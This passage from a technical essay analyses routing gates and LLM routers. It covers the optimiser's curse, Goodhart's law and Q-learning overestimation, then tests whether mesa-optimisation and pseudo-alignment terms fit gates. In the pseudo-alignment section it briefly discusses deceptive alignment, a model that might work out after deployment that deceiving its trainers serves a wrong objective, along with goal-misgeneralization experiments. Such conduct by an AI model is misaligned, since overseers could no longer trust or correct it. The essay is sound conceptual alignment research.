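| 4 | 77% | 0.39 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 95% | 0.47 | 1.43 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

With eight rival experts, the gate performs worse than random choice. But its winning estimate has doubled, so anyone judging the gate by its own estimates would conclude that the extra experts had helped.

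Part of the harm comes from treating an exactly known value and noisy estimates as equally reliable. If the estimate for the good expert were as noisy as the others, the gate choosing between that expert and eight rivals would select the good one 22 per cent of the time, twice as often as chance.

More options don't always hurt. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses systems that propose several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. Suppose the measured values of K candidates have a standard deviation of σ, and a share h² of their variance reflects real differences. On average, the best-measured candidate is then truly better than the mean candidate by

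$$h^2\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average of the highest of K standard normal draws. Its measured lead is $\sigma\kappa_K$, so noise accounts for the rest. If experts differ in true value with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has the same size, the selected expert beats the average one by 0.40 when the gate has two to choose from and by 1.05 when it has nine. The overestimate grows by the same amount, but the choice still improves. In the example with rivals worth 0, each newcomer adds noise and no value.

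Adding data has a different effect from adding experts. With 25 independent observations of each of the eight rivals instead of one, the standard deviation of each estimate falls to 0.2, the error rate to 5 per cent and the average loss to 0.02. A gate that has explored too little can gain both from trying more experts and from trying each one more often, so the effect of adding experts could help show whether too little exploration is the problem.

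### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone uses it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it. In the regressional form, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. In the extremal form, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen because the measure came from an overly simple model, or because the goal itself behaves differently there.

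The gate with noisy rivals is a regressional case. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this form cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat and recommends Bayesian reasoning. The two statements are compatible because an inexact estimate will always differ from the true value, but a gate can allow for the expected difference before it compares experts. Smith and Winkler propose the same remedy, combining each estimate with a prior expectation.

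If the gate in the example uses a prior in which the rivals' values are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise has four times the variance of the prior, so the gate should multiply each rival's estimate by 0.2. A rival then needs an estimate above 2.5 to win, and the error rate with eight rivals falls from 95 to 5 per cent without any new data. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the prior. And if all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, the correction shrinks them in the same proportion, so the gate's forecast becomes accurate but its choice doesn't change.

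Extremal errors can do nearly as much damage as noise while occurring much less often. Suppose the gate's estimates of the eight rivals are exact on familiar inputs. Independently for each rival, 1 per cent of inputs are unfamiliar, and on these the rival is worth −5 but its estimate is 10. The gate errs on only 8 per cent of inputs, but loses 0.43 on average, nearly as much as the noisy gate. More observations of familiar inputs wouldn't reduce this loss. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar contrast in a model where the measure is the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors do little damage, but if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, measure and goal become negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

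### Overestimation in Q-learning

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the overestimates can feed into later estimates. Q-learning updates the value of an action towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, and takes the highest current estimate as that best value. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the resulting error. If n next actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, one update overestimates by an average of

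$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

With five actions, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the overestimate is 0.06, which can exceed the difference in value between neighbouring steps on a long path to a reward. In the simulated robot experiments, the best-performing method failed completely when the discount factor was 0.98 or higher. With one of the less successful methods, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the final reward was 1.

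Q-learning can overestimate the value of the next choice in a network with gates in several layers, but not in one where a single gate selects one expert per input, because there is no next choice. In an invented example, the first gate selects between a route to a single expert known to be worth 0.5 and a route to a second gate with eight experts. All eight are worth 0, but their estimates are as noisy as those used before. The highest of the eight estimates averages 1.42, so the first gate learns to prefer the worthless route.

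Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed separating selection from evaluation as a remedy. The method learns two sets of estimates from different samples, picks the best action with one set and reads its value from the other. If an action ranks highest in the first set because of a chance overestimate, there is no reason to expect the second set to overestimate it too. In the example with two routes, the second set values the worthless route at 0 on average, and the first gate learns to avoid it.

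The double estimator doesn't find the best expert for a gate that makes only one choice. In the original example, its estimate for the choice made with eight rivals would average about 0.03. That is correct, but the gate would still have chosen wrongly 95 per cent of the time. Van Hasselt notes more generally that the method is not a full solution, because the selected action may not be the best one, and shows that it can underestimate the best value.

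In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) tested whether overestimation hurts in practice, using DQN, a deep network that learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. DQN overestimated the value of its own policy in all six games plotted in the paper, and in two games with extreme overestimates, its scores dropped as the overestimates began. The double version gave more accurate values and much higher scores on several games. They also note that overestimating every action equally would do no harm, since the actions' ranking would stay the same.

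These errors can arise even without random rewards. In one demonstration, a polynomial was fitted to exact samples of the true value of each of ten equally good actions. Each polynomial was wrong between its own sampled points, and the highest of the ten estimates was above the true value almost everywhere.

### Routers that choose between language models

Recent evidence on learned value estimates comes mainly from routers that send each query to one of several complete language models. These routers sit outside the models, but many predict a score for each option and compare the scores, as a value-based gate does. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, reports a finding by Lai and Ye (2026) that such routers increasingly select the most expensive model as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do. Lai and Ye attribute this to a mismatch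 between training and use. The router learns to predict scores accurately, but it chooses by their order, which a small error can reverse when scores are nearly tied.

The mismatch involves a second quantity, the prediction loss, which an engineer did write down. Suppose two models are worth 0.50 and 0.52. Estimates of 0.51 and 0.50 are very accurate but select the worse model, while estimates of 0.30 and 0.40 are poor but select the better one. Switching from the poor estimates to the accurate ones improves the prediction loss but lowers J by 0.02. This drop in quality is trivial because it arises only between near-ties. It matters more when the slightly preferred model costs ten times as much.

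The optimiser's curse alone doesn't explain why the errors favour the expensive model. Equal and independent noise would scatter the choices among near-tied models, but *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) finds that the learned scores persistently favour costly models. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) suggests a reason. The routers it examined had learned which models are strong overall but couldn't predict which would succeed on a particular hard query, so they selected the top-ranked model far more often than its successes justified. This is almost the opposite of selecting estimates that are too high by chance, because the routers' estimates vary too little from one query to the next.

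Better information helps with both problems. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noise in the results of single queries, and reports higher accuracy after averaging results over clusters of similar queries. In *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026), a language model chose which other model should handle each of 2,919 tasks. It scored 41.41 on average when given only the task description, and 47.74 when also given statistics on the models' past performance. The paper attributes much of the remaining gap to missing information rather than weak reasoning.

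Comparisons with an ideal router can exaggerate the shortfall, because the curse affects them too. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) defines the ideal by each model's expected performance on each prompt, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose two models each have an even chance of answering any prompt correctly, and a researcher runs each once. If the ideal router is credited whenever either answer is right, it scores 75 per cent, but no router that must choose beforehand could exceed 50. Extra models can also add errors and may offer little benefit. According to *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), even a router that knew exactly how hard each query was would gain at most one percentage point from having more than two models to choose from.

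### Is the estimate a proxy?

A gate that takes noisy estimates at face value seems to be optimising a proxy under the three-part checklist. The estimate exists before the gate selects anything, and switching from the good expert to an overestimated rival raises the estimate while lowering J. The gate selects the highest estimate exactly, so there is no search error. With eight rivals it does worse than random choice, so J has fallen relative to almost any baseline. The Bayesian correction strengthens this reading because it repairs most of the damage by changing what the gate maximises, using the same data.

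That nobody specified the errors as a goal is a weak reply, since nobody specified the surrogate created by a biased gradient either.

A stronger reply is that learning moves the estimate towards J. Suppose the gate in the example keeps learning, averaging in a new observation each time it selects a rival. When it selects an overestimated rival, the new observations tend to lower that rival's average. Once the average is below 0.5, the gate never selects that rival again. With eight rivals this takes about seven wrong selections in total, after which the gate always selects the good expert. A gate trained on a blended loss or a strong balancing loss wouldn't recover, because further training would keep optimising the wrong quantity.

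Underestimates don't correct themselves. If one of the rivals were really worth 1, there would still be a 31 per cent chance that its first estimate was below 0.5, and a gate that always took the highest estimate would then never try it again. The same noise can therefore cause a lasting failure of exploration as well as a short-lived pursuit of errors.

More data will not always remove the error. Thrun and Schwartz expect overestimation to fade for methods that can store an unlimited number of examples, but not for networks of fixed size, which often retain some error however long they train. Such a persistent error gives the gate a definite second objective, as does an extremal error that never shows up in the training data. Freezing the gate also makes its remaining errors permanent, although they are still measurement errors that new observations could correct.

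Imperfect search is the better label when the errors come from too few observations and shrink with learning. Proxy optimisation fits when the value estimator converges on wrong values and the gate keeps maximising them.

### Which gates choose this way

The argument covers gates that estimate a value for each option and select the highest. These include the gates that Rosenbaum and colleagues trained with Q-learning and advantage learning, policies that select among options by estimated value, and language-model routers that predict a score for each model. The argument does not cover gates trained with REINFORCE, because they never take a maximum over value estimates.

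The argument also doesn't carry over directly to an ordinary softmax gate trained by backpropagation, because the gate's scores aren't estimates of value. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the gate's output, and the differences between scores don't measure how much better one expert is than another. If a sampling gate has two frozen experts and one is better by 0.01, exact training keeps widening the gap between their scores without limit, whereas the gap between correct value estimates would settle at 0.01.

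Top-k selection brings back part of the problem because training on random batches leaves random errors in the scores, and it favours experts whose errors are positive. That can start the feedback loop behind collapse. Unlike the optimiser's curse, this loop doesn't require anyone to mistake a score for a value.

In a much weaker sense, the curse affects every gate. A network trained on a finite data set maximises J as measured on that data, so it usually performs better on that data than on new inputs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* counts such overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law. But the same is true of the experts and any other trained network.

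## Whether pseudo-alignment and mesa-optimiser describe a gate

AI-safety researchers worry about trained networks that pursue objectives of their own, and a gate that picks the expert with the highest estimated value resembles one. Most of the vocabulary for this worry comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

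Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. If it finds a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser, and the criterion it uses to select among possible outputs is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective the base optimiser found that worked well in training, and programmers don't specify it.

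A system's behavioural objective is the one its behaviour appears to optimise. Almost everything has one, including a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but runs no search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore define an optimiser by its internal structure. Two gates could choose the same experts for every input even if only one gate was an optimiser.

Outer alignment means that the base objective matches what the programmers want, and inner alignment means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues don't discuss gates, but their definitions apply to several of the earlier cases. The base objective is the criterion that the base optimiser actually uses, so it includes any balancing term. If training blends experts that the finished system will run one at a time, the base objective is the loss of the blend. When such an objective differs from J, outer alignment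 fails. This can happen in a gate that represents no objective, so a surrogate objective is not a mesa-objective. If a biased update is not the gradient of any function, the base objective is not well defined.

### Does a gate search?

A top-1 gate arguably counts as an optimiser because, for each input, it computes a score for every expert and picks the expert with the highest score. The experts are the options, the score is the criterion being maximised, and the definition sets no minimum number of options.

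But by the same reasoning, every image classifier would be an optimiser, because it computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues say that training optimises image classifiers for low error, but that classifiers don't in general perform optimisation themselves. A top-1 gate is in effect a classifier whose labels are experts, so it is hard to see why the gate would be an optimiser if the classifier isn't.

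What the scores represent matters more. A chess program's score for a move estimates how good the resulting position will be, whereas a classifier's score for "cat" doesn't estimate the consequences of answering "cat". An ordinary softmax gate's scores are like the classifier's because they don't measure how well each expert would do. A gate that learns to estimate this is closer to the chess program.

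*Selection vs Control*, a blog post responding to the paper, divides optimisation into two clusters. A selection process, such as a program that tries out many designs and outputs the best, can evaluate any option before it commits. In the extreme case, evaluation takes so little compute that the program checks every option and outputs the maximum. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path on which every decision counts. According to the post, Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection.

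A top-1 gate looks like this extreme case, but it checks only its own scores and then runs one expert. A system that ran all the experts and kept the best answer would be a clearer example of selection. The post also counts bandit problems as control, because each choice brings a real gain or loss as well as information. If routing among frozen experts is a bandit problem, as *Peculiarities of Mixture-of-Expert Optimization* says, then a gate that learns by trial counts as control, like the missile.

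In deep learning, Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a neural network that runs an optimisation process, "not some emergent subagent inside that neural network". They also warn against equating the term with "subsystem" or "subagent", so the fact that a gate is a separate part that makes choices is no evidence that it is a mesa-optimiser. A gate could still qualify if the experts are frozen or the gate has its own learning algorithm, because one can then treat the gate as the learned algorithm and the experts as its surroundings. If gradient descent trains everything together, the learned algorithm is the whole model, and the gate is one step in its computation.

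### Hard-coded search with a learned objective

The closest fit in the paper is a system in which programmers write the search and training supplies only the objective function. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this design could make unintended mesa-optimisation less likely, because a network gains less from developing its own search if it already has a strong one. Their example is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore possible sequences of moves.

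Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that the design could reduce misalignment. Training usually selects a network for its outputs, so a wrong internal objective can persist if it produces good outputs. If training instead rewards a model for predicting the base objective, and a hard-coded optimiser acts on the predictions, training corrects a bad prediction even when the resulting action was good. They still call this system a "mesa-optimizer". They also describe TreeQN, a Q-learning agent with a tree search built into its network, as an optimiser by design.

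A value-based gate has the same design on a smaller scale. Training supplies the value estimates, and a programmer writes the code that picks the highest. A router that predicts each language model's score on a query works the same way. These are the gates that could most plausibly be called mesa-optimisers.

Even so, the search adds very little. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation by how many times a search can halve its space of options. Choosing one of eight experts amounts to three halvings, and choosing six of 64 amounts to about 26. But the gate makes the second choice by ranking 64 numbers, not by comparing the 75 million possible combinations, and nearly all the work went into training the network that produces those numbers. The gate also can't find extreme actions outside the scope that the designers intended, which is the paper's worry about mesa-optimisers, because it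 can do no worse than pick the worst expert on its list.

One caveat in the paper does apply to gates. A model trained to predict the base objective can still be wrong on inputs unlike its training data, because many different models fit the same data. The gate that overvalued its rivals on rare, unfamiliar inputs had this problem.

### Three kinds of pseudo-alignment

A mesa-optimiser is pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly on future data. In the paper's example, an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes, and every door in training is red. An agent whose objective is to reach red things would do as well in training as one whose objective is to reach doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that seeks red things would go to the red objects.

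A pseudo-aligned system must do well in training, and a harmfully collapsed gate already makes bad choices there. Hubinger and colleagues accept that a mesa-optimiser can be misaligned on the training data, especially early on. So even if such a gate were a mesa-optimiser with a wrong objective, it would be openly misaligned rather than pseudo-aligned. Some collapsed gates do no visible harm in training, such as those in the networks of Rosenbaum and colleagues that matched an ordinary network. But such a gate is pseudo-aligned only if it also has an internal objective that makes it choose badly on new data.

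Hubinger and colleagues divide pseudo-alignment into three kinds. In one, proxy alignment, the mesa-optimiser pursues something that correlates with the base objective in training. One of their example cleaning robots maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, which keeps the floor clean until the robot discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another maximises the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors while they are the easiest source of dust, then vacuums up the soil in a potted plant.

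The most similar gate is one trained with a strong balancing loss, since an even load sometimes helps J and sometimes hurts it. However, a programmer wrote that loss into the base objective, so this is a problem of outer alignment. It would be proxy alignment in the paper's sense only if the gate had acquired an even load as its own objective from a loss with no term for load. The robots can also act on the world to get more of their proxy. A single gate that routes each input once can't change the input to raise its score, although a gate in an early layer can affect what later gates receive.

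Approximate alignment occurs when a network can't represent the base objective exactly and ends up with a close approximation. This matches a value-based gate well. In an invented example, expert A is worth x² on input x and expert B is always worth 0.5. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gate can represent A's value only as a straight line. The best-fitting line is

$$\hat{V}_A(x) = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$$

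A becomes the better expert at x = 0.71, but the gate switches to it at 0.67, so it picks the worse expert on 4 per cent of the training inputs. This lowers the average value across all training inputs by about 0.001. On a new input of −1, A is worth 1, but the gate estimates its value at −1.17 and picks B, which lowers the value obtained by 0.5.

An ordinary softmax gate can't fail in quite this way, because its scores don't approximate values. Errors from too few observations don't fit either, because more data would remove them without changing what the network can represent.

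A mesa-optimiser is suboptimality-aligned if it has a wrong objective but makes mistakes that lead it to behave well. The paper's example is a robot that aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and cleans because it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. The term does not fit a gate that gets stuck while maximising J. The closest description of such a gate is a mesa-optimiser that has the right objective and makes harmful mistakes, a case Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude. The mistakes in their definition also occur in the network's own search, whereas collapse results from the search that trains the network.

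The practical difference is the effect of correcting the mistake. A robot that learned that dirt survives cleaning would stop cleaning, which would lower the base objective. Giving a gate better information about neglected experts should raise J. In the robot-vision system of Wang and colleagues, for example, success rates rose when the gate began with all six experts active. A router would be suboptimality-aligned if, say, it chose the model with the longest predicted answer but badly underestimated how much one verbose, unreliable model writes. More accurate predictions would then make its choices worse.

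Two later posts extend the idea, but neither extension covers collapsed gates. *(Non-deceptive) Suboptimality Alignment* proposes a slightly different definition and counts humans who have sex with birth control as misaligned with evolution. In that example, too, the objective differed from evolution's before contraception revealed this. In *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, Hubinger writes that the original paper may have seriously understated the importance of suboptimality alignment. His concern is a model with a wrong objective that has not yet worked out that deceiving its trainers would serve that objective, but might work this out after deployment. According to the 2019 paper, deceptive alignment requires an objective that extends across weight updates and some model of the training objective, and a gate that scores experts for the current token has neither.

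### A gate that follows a coincidental cue

The terms fit better when a gate routes well throughout training and fails afterwards. Suppose a gate sends scanned pages to one of two frozen experts, one for handwriting and one for print, and in the training data every handwritten page is yellow and every printed page is white. The gate can route every training page correctly by colour alone. If it learns to do that, it will send white handwritten pages to the print expert after training.

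This gate resembles the agent that reaches red things instead of doors. It did well in training and fails on new data, yet it still distinguishes colours and routes by them as reliably as before. It fails because the training data didn't distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, a problem that Hubinger and colleagues call unidentifiability. This is neither of the two failures that earlier sections tried to tell apart, because training optimised J alone, with no surrogate objective, and the search reached an excellent value of J.

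The closest published text to this case is a blog post, *malign generalization without internal search*. It describes an agent that checks a fixed list of conditions, each of which triggers its own routine, as a gate triggers an expert. In its example, the agent learns to land a lunar module by firing thrusters according to where the red ground is, because every landing pad in training is painted red. If a crater is red and the pad is blue, it lands competently in the crater. The post argues that this can't be a failure of mesa-optimisation, because the agent never searches for actions that score well on an internal objective.

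Hubinger replied in the comments that this was "just optimization where the objective is determined by a switch statement" and fitted the framework neatly. The post's author answered that one might as well describe a calculator as maximising the probability of its own outputs, since neither description explains how the machine works. Whether Hubinger's description suits a gate should depend on what the gate selects. An expert inside a language model is usually a small network that does one step of a computation, so it runs no search that a switched objective could direct. His description is more plausible if a router selects between planning programs or complete language models. Even then, the mesa-optimiser would be the whole system, and the router would only determine which objective it pursued.

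The same post points out that the landing agent can be described as mistaking the crater for a pad, or as correctly finding red ground and having a different goal. Both descriptions fit the same program. The page gate can also be described in both ways, so calling it pseudo-aligned adds little unless something inside the gate corresponds to a goal.

The experimental evidence concerns whole agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to visit a set of spheres in the correct order, and trained alongside an expert bot that did so. By imitating the bot, the trained agent typically got the order right on its first try. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it instead of exploring, even though it received negative rewards that it could observe. Following had coincided with success throughout training. The choice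 between following and exploring resembles a gate's choice between two routines, but the experiment doesn't isolate a part of the network that makes this choice. It is reasonable to infer that gates pick up coincidental cues in the same way, since gradient descent trains them too, but the works discussed here don't demonstrate it.

### Do dependencies between parts favour proxies?

The best textual support for linking joint training to proxies is Hubinger and colleagues' passage headed "Subprocess interdependence". Gradient descent adjusts each parameter to improve the base objective given the current values of all the others. If a process in a network is useful only in combination with several others, developing it does not improve the objective until those others exist. Training should therefore tend to develop processes with few dependencies first.

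Hubinger and colleagues then apply this to objectives. To pursue a proxy, a mesa-optimiser has to model how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the base objective, it may also need to model how the proxy affects the base objective. So they expect mesa-optimisers to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps to become robustly aligned later, though they call the argument informal.

The point about dependencies describes the loop between a gate and its neglected experts well. But this part of the argument involves no proxy, because every adjustment improves the base objective itself. The argument introduces a proxy when it assumes that the network first computes its effect on one quantity and then that quantity's effect on another. An ordinary gate turns an input into scores without modelling either effect.

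A weaker version of the argument, about cues instead of objectives, can be tested on the gate that sorts pages. Suppose two visual features, a and b, are each 1 or −1 at random, and a page is handwritten when they match. Neither feature tells the gate anything without the other. The colour c is 1 for yellow and −1 for white. The gate chooses the handwriting expert with probability σ(s), where

$$s = wc + uv\,ab$$

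The weight w controls the use of colour, and u and v control the two halves of the correct rule. The right expert has a loss of 0 and the wrong one a loss of 1. The gate starts with w = 0 and u = v = 0.01.

If colour indicates the right expert on 90 per cent of training pages, the initial gradient of J is 0.2 for w but only 0.0025 for u and for v, so at first the gate learns to use colour 80 times as fast as it learns either half of the correct rule. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that a gate following the exact gradient chooses the right expert, both on training pages and on new pages where colour always indicates the wrong one. Time is again the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

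| Colour cue in training | Time | Training pages | New pages with colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of pages | 25 | 85 | 7 |
| Right on 90% of pages | 200 | Over 99 | 99 |
| Always right | 25 | 95 | 5 |
| Always right | 200 | Over 99 | 3 |

When the training data contains some exceptions, the gate behaves much as the passage predicts. It relies on colour first and learns the correct rule later, and the rule overtakes colour at about time 100. When there are no exceptions, the correct rule takes more than 5,000 units of time to overtake colour. By then the gate is doing so well that hardly any gradient remains. At time 200, the two gates look almost identical on their training pages.

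This supports the idea that training favours the simpler cue, but not the idea that joint training causes proxies. The experts in the calculation are frozen, so the only dependency is between two parts of the gate. J also rises throughout, so the gate never sacrifices it for a second quantity. If the experts did learn, routing by colour could make the colour rule partly correct. A handwriting expert trained only on yellow pages might read white ones badly, so sending it white handwriting would no longer be clearly right.

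The passage also fits collapse poorly. Hubinger and colleagues expect a network to pursue proxies early and possibly improve with more training, but in collapse, further training narrows the gate's choice.

### Later definitions and their critics

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger later separated two ways of failing on new data. A system is capability-robust if it still performs well on its behavioural objective, and objective-robust if the best policy for that behavioural objective is acceptable by the standard of the base objective. Hubinger also narrowed "inner alignment" to apply only to mesa-optimisers, meaning systems that mechanically implement search. A collection of heuristics would probably not count unless it guided a planning process.

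Objective robustness is a better term than pseudo-alignment for the page gate, because we can say the gate isn't objective-robust without deciding whether it searches, as long as routing by colour is a fair account of what its behaviour optimises. The term doesn't help with a collapsed gate, which performs badly on the inputs it trained on.

Capability and objective can also be hard to separate. One commenter on the post expected both kinds of robustness to improve smoothly with data and model size, with no clear divide between them. A page gate that has learned to use colour and, to some extent, letter shapes might misroute half of the white handwritten pages. It could be competently following a mixed cue or incompetently pursuing J.

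*Outer vs inner misalignment* includes one framing that classifies systems by their behaviour rather than their internal objectives. It takes a policy that gets high reward in training and puts it in a new environment. If the policy becomes incompetent, its capabilities have failed to generalise. If it behaves competently but badly, the failure is outer misalignment when the original reward function still gives a high score, and inner misalignment when the score is low. By this standard, the page gate is an inner alignment failure, provided that steady routing by colour counts as competent. The test doesn't apply to a harmfully collapsed gate, because that gate didn't do well in training.

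*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* raises a more basic objection. The base objective rates whole networks, while a mesa-objective rates the options that one network searches through. The post argues that, because the two functions take different kinds of input, it is unclear what it would mean for them to agree.

One reply in the comments proposes a translation. If the base objective is an average rating of the network's outputs over many tasks, one can compare that rating with the network's own. A top-1 gate with frozen experts fits this proposal. Let i_θ(x) be the expert that a gate with weights θ chooses for input x, and let ℓ be that expert's loss. Then

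$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\ell(x, i_\theta(x))\big]$$

Here −ℓ(x, i) rates each expert on a single input, and so does the gate's score. The two agree on an input if both are highest for the same expert. The translation fails with a balancing loss, because the objective then depends on the whole batch. If the experts are still learning, −ℓ(x, i) changes as they improve, so a gate can stop agreeing with J even though its own scores stay the same.

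Other critics doubt that the distinction between inner and outer misalignment is stable. According to *Pop quiz*, classifying a failure may require knowing what reward the designers would have given in situations that never came up in training, and the answer depends on which counterfactual one chooses. The post makes an exception for simple cases with a programmed objective. Most gates are such cases, because J is a formula that anyone can compute for a new input if they know the right answer. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* adds that the terms were meant for systems that have to capture all human values, and become confusing for narrow systems, where a reward for the task seems to be enough. Some of this confusion arises with gates, since a loss that measures only accuracy is too narrow for an engineer who also wants speed.

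*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* rejects the strategy of writing a loss function that captures what people want and then getting the AI to care only about that loss. It argues that a loss doesn't have to reflect the designers' wishes, because its purpose is to shape the network. For example, Gong and colleagues got their best gates from an update designed to depart from the gradient of the stated objective.

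## How to tell a surrogate objective from imperfect search

If a gate sends every input to the same expert, its training may have optimised a surrogate objective well or optimised J badly, and the gate's choices fit both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a general form of this problem arises for human behaviour. An AI system that tries to infer what a person wants by watching them has to estimate both their goal and their skill in pursuing it, and either one can explain a bad result.

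In their setup, a reward function R scores every action in every state. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Their Theorem 1 shows that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π when given that reward function. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Conversely, any planner that can output π does so for at least one reward function. Observing the policy therefore can't rule out any reward function, and it rules out very few planners.

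### One gate under four descriptions

A top-1 gate with frozen experts fits Armstrong and Mindermann's setup if we treat the inputs as states and the experts as actions, though they don't discuss gates. In an invented example, one expert is good at prose and the other at computer code, and J is 1 for a correct match and 0 for a wrong one. The gate sends every input to the prose expert, and at least four descriptions fit this behaviour.

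| Goal | Way of choosing | Mistakes by the gate's own goal |
|---|---|---|
| J | Right on prose, wrong on code | All the code inputs |
| 1 for the prose expert, 0 for the other | Always takes the highest reward | None |
| 0 for everything | Takes the prose expert whatever the goal | None |
| −1 for the prose expert, 0 for the other | Always takes the lowest reward | Every input |

The first row pairs the right goal with a poor chooser, and the second pairs an odd goal with a perfect one. The last three rows are Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs, which exist for any policy.

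Preferring the simplest description doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Running a planner on a reward function takes hardly any extra code, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also turn the policy π into any of the degenerate pairs, such as the one that rewards whatever π does, so these pairs are always among the simplest. Flipping the signs of both the goal and the planner also adds almost no code, so for every pair with the goal J there is a similarly simple pair with the goal −J.

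They also argue, less formally, that any description of a person that we would accept is much more complex. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument may not apply to gates. J is often a one-line formula and the training code is short, so "this code, run on J" could be the simplest description of a gate with thousands of weights. But "reward whatever the gate from this code does" is only slightly longer, and a difference of a few lines is weak evidence because the lengths depend on the programming language.

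Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about goals or rationality that can't come from observation. The checklist for proxy optimisation includes one such assumption, which is that a quantity qualifies only if someone can define it without looking at where training ended. This requirement excludes the second row of the table. The exclusion is sensible, but no experiment on the gate's choices could have established it.

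### What an engineer can see and change

The theorem assumes an observer who knows the policy and the environment perfectly but knows nothing else about the agent. The blog post *Learning human preferences* calls this black-box knowledge, meaning a full map from inputs to outputs. An engineer knows much more about a gate, including its update rule, its scores and its training history, and can retrain it under other conditions.

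The engineer also knows J, and so only has to find out which function the training was optimising. The observer in the paper has to guess what is good for the person, and for any policy the observer follows, there is a reward function under which the resulting loss is at least half the worst possible.

Retraining is especially useful because a planner is a function from goals to policies, and training code can run on more than one goal. Suppose the engineer changes J so that the code expert is better on every input, then retrains the gate for long enough. A chooser that takes the prose expert whatever the goal would still take it, so if the new gate picks the code expert, that description is wrong. The update rule also helps because the engineer can derive the blended loss, for example, from the training code alone, before seeing what the gate chooses.

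This reply has a limit, which is an inference from the formalism. Let T be the step that turns J into a surrogate, such as replacing the average loss with the loss of the average, and let q be a planner that climbs whatever it receives exactly. Now define another planner by

$$p(J) = q(T(J))$$

The pair (q, T(J)) describes a perfect optimiser of a surrogate, and the pair (p, J) describes a poor optimiser of J. Both produce the same gate for any J, random seed and length of training, so no retraining can separate them. Whether T belongs to the goal or to the search is a choice of terminology. The checklist assigns T to the goal if T(J) can be written down in advance and conflicts with J. Someone who disagrees would still predict the same experimental results, and would still have to change T, rather than search harder, to repair the gate.

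Access to the mechanism isn't enough to identify what its parts represent either. In a comment, Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a complete model of a brain would help without a function that takes a snapshot of it and returns beliefs, preferences and biases. A softmax gate poses a smaller version of this problem, since nothing in its weights identifies a score as an estimate of value.

### Five tests

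The following tests are inferences from the earlier cases. The works cited here ran several of them separately, usually for other purposes.

| Test | If training climbs a surrogate | If training searches J imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Train longer with the same estimator | The surrogate rises or levels off, while J stalls or falls | J rises, perhaps after a long delay, or stalls |
| Swap in an unbiased estimator | The gate moves away from where it had settled, and J improves | Little changes apart from the noise |
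| Force exploration, then stop | The gate returns to its old choices | The gate keeps a better expert that it has found |
| Add experts | The surrogate improves, while J may fall | J improves or stays about the same |
| Compare with an ideal gate | The ideal gate is better on J but worse on the surrogate | The ideal gate is better on the quantity used in training |

Longer training is the weakest test, because a stall is consistent with both a surrogate objective and imperfect search. Training the gate and experts jointly can also deepen a local optimum. Suppose the favoured expert has a loss of 1 and a neglected one has a loss of 1.2. If more training lowers the favoured expert's loss to 0.5 and leaves the other unchanged, switching to the neglected expert would raise the loss by 0.7 instead of 0.2.

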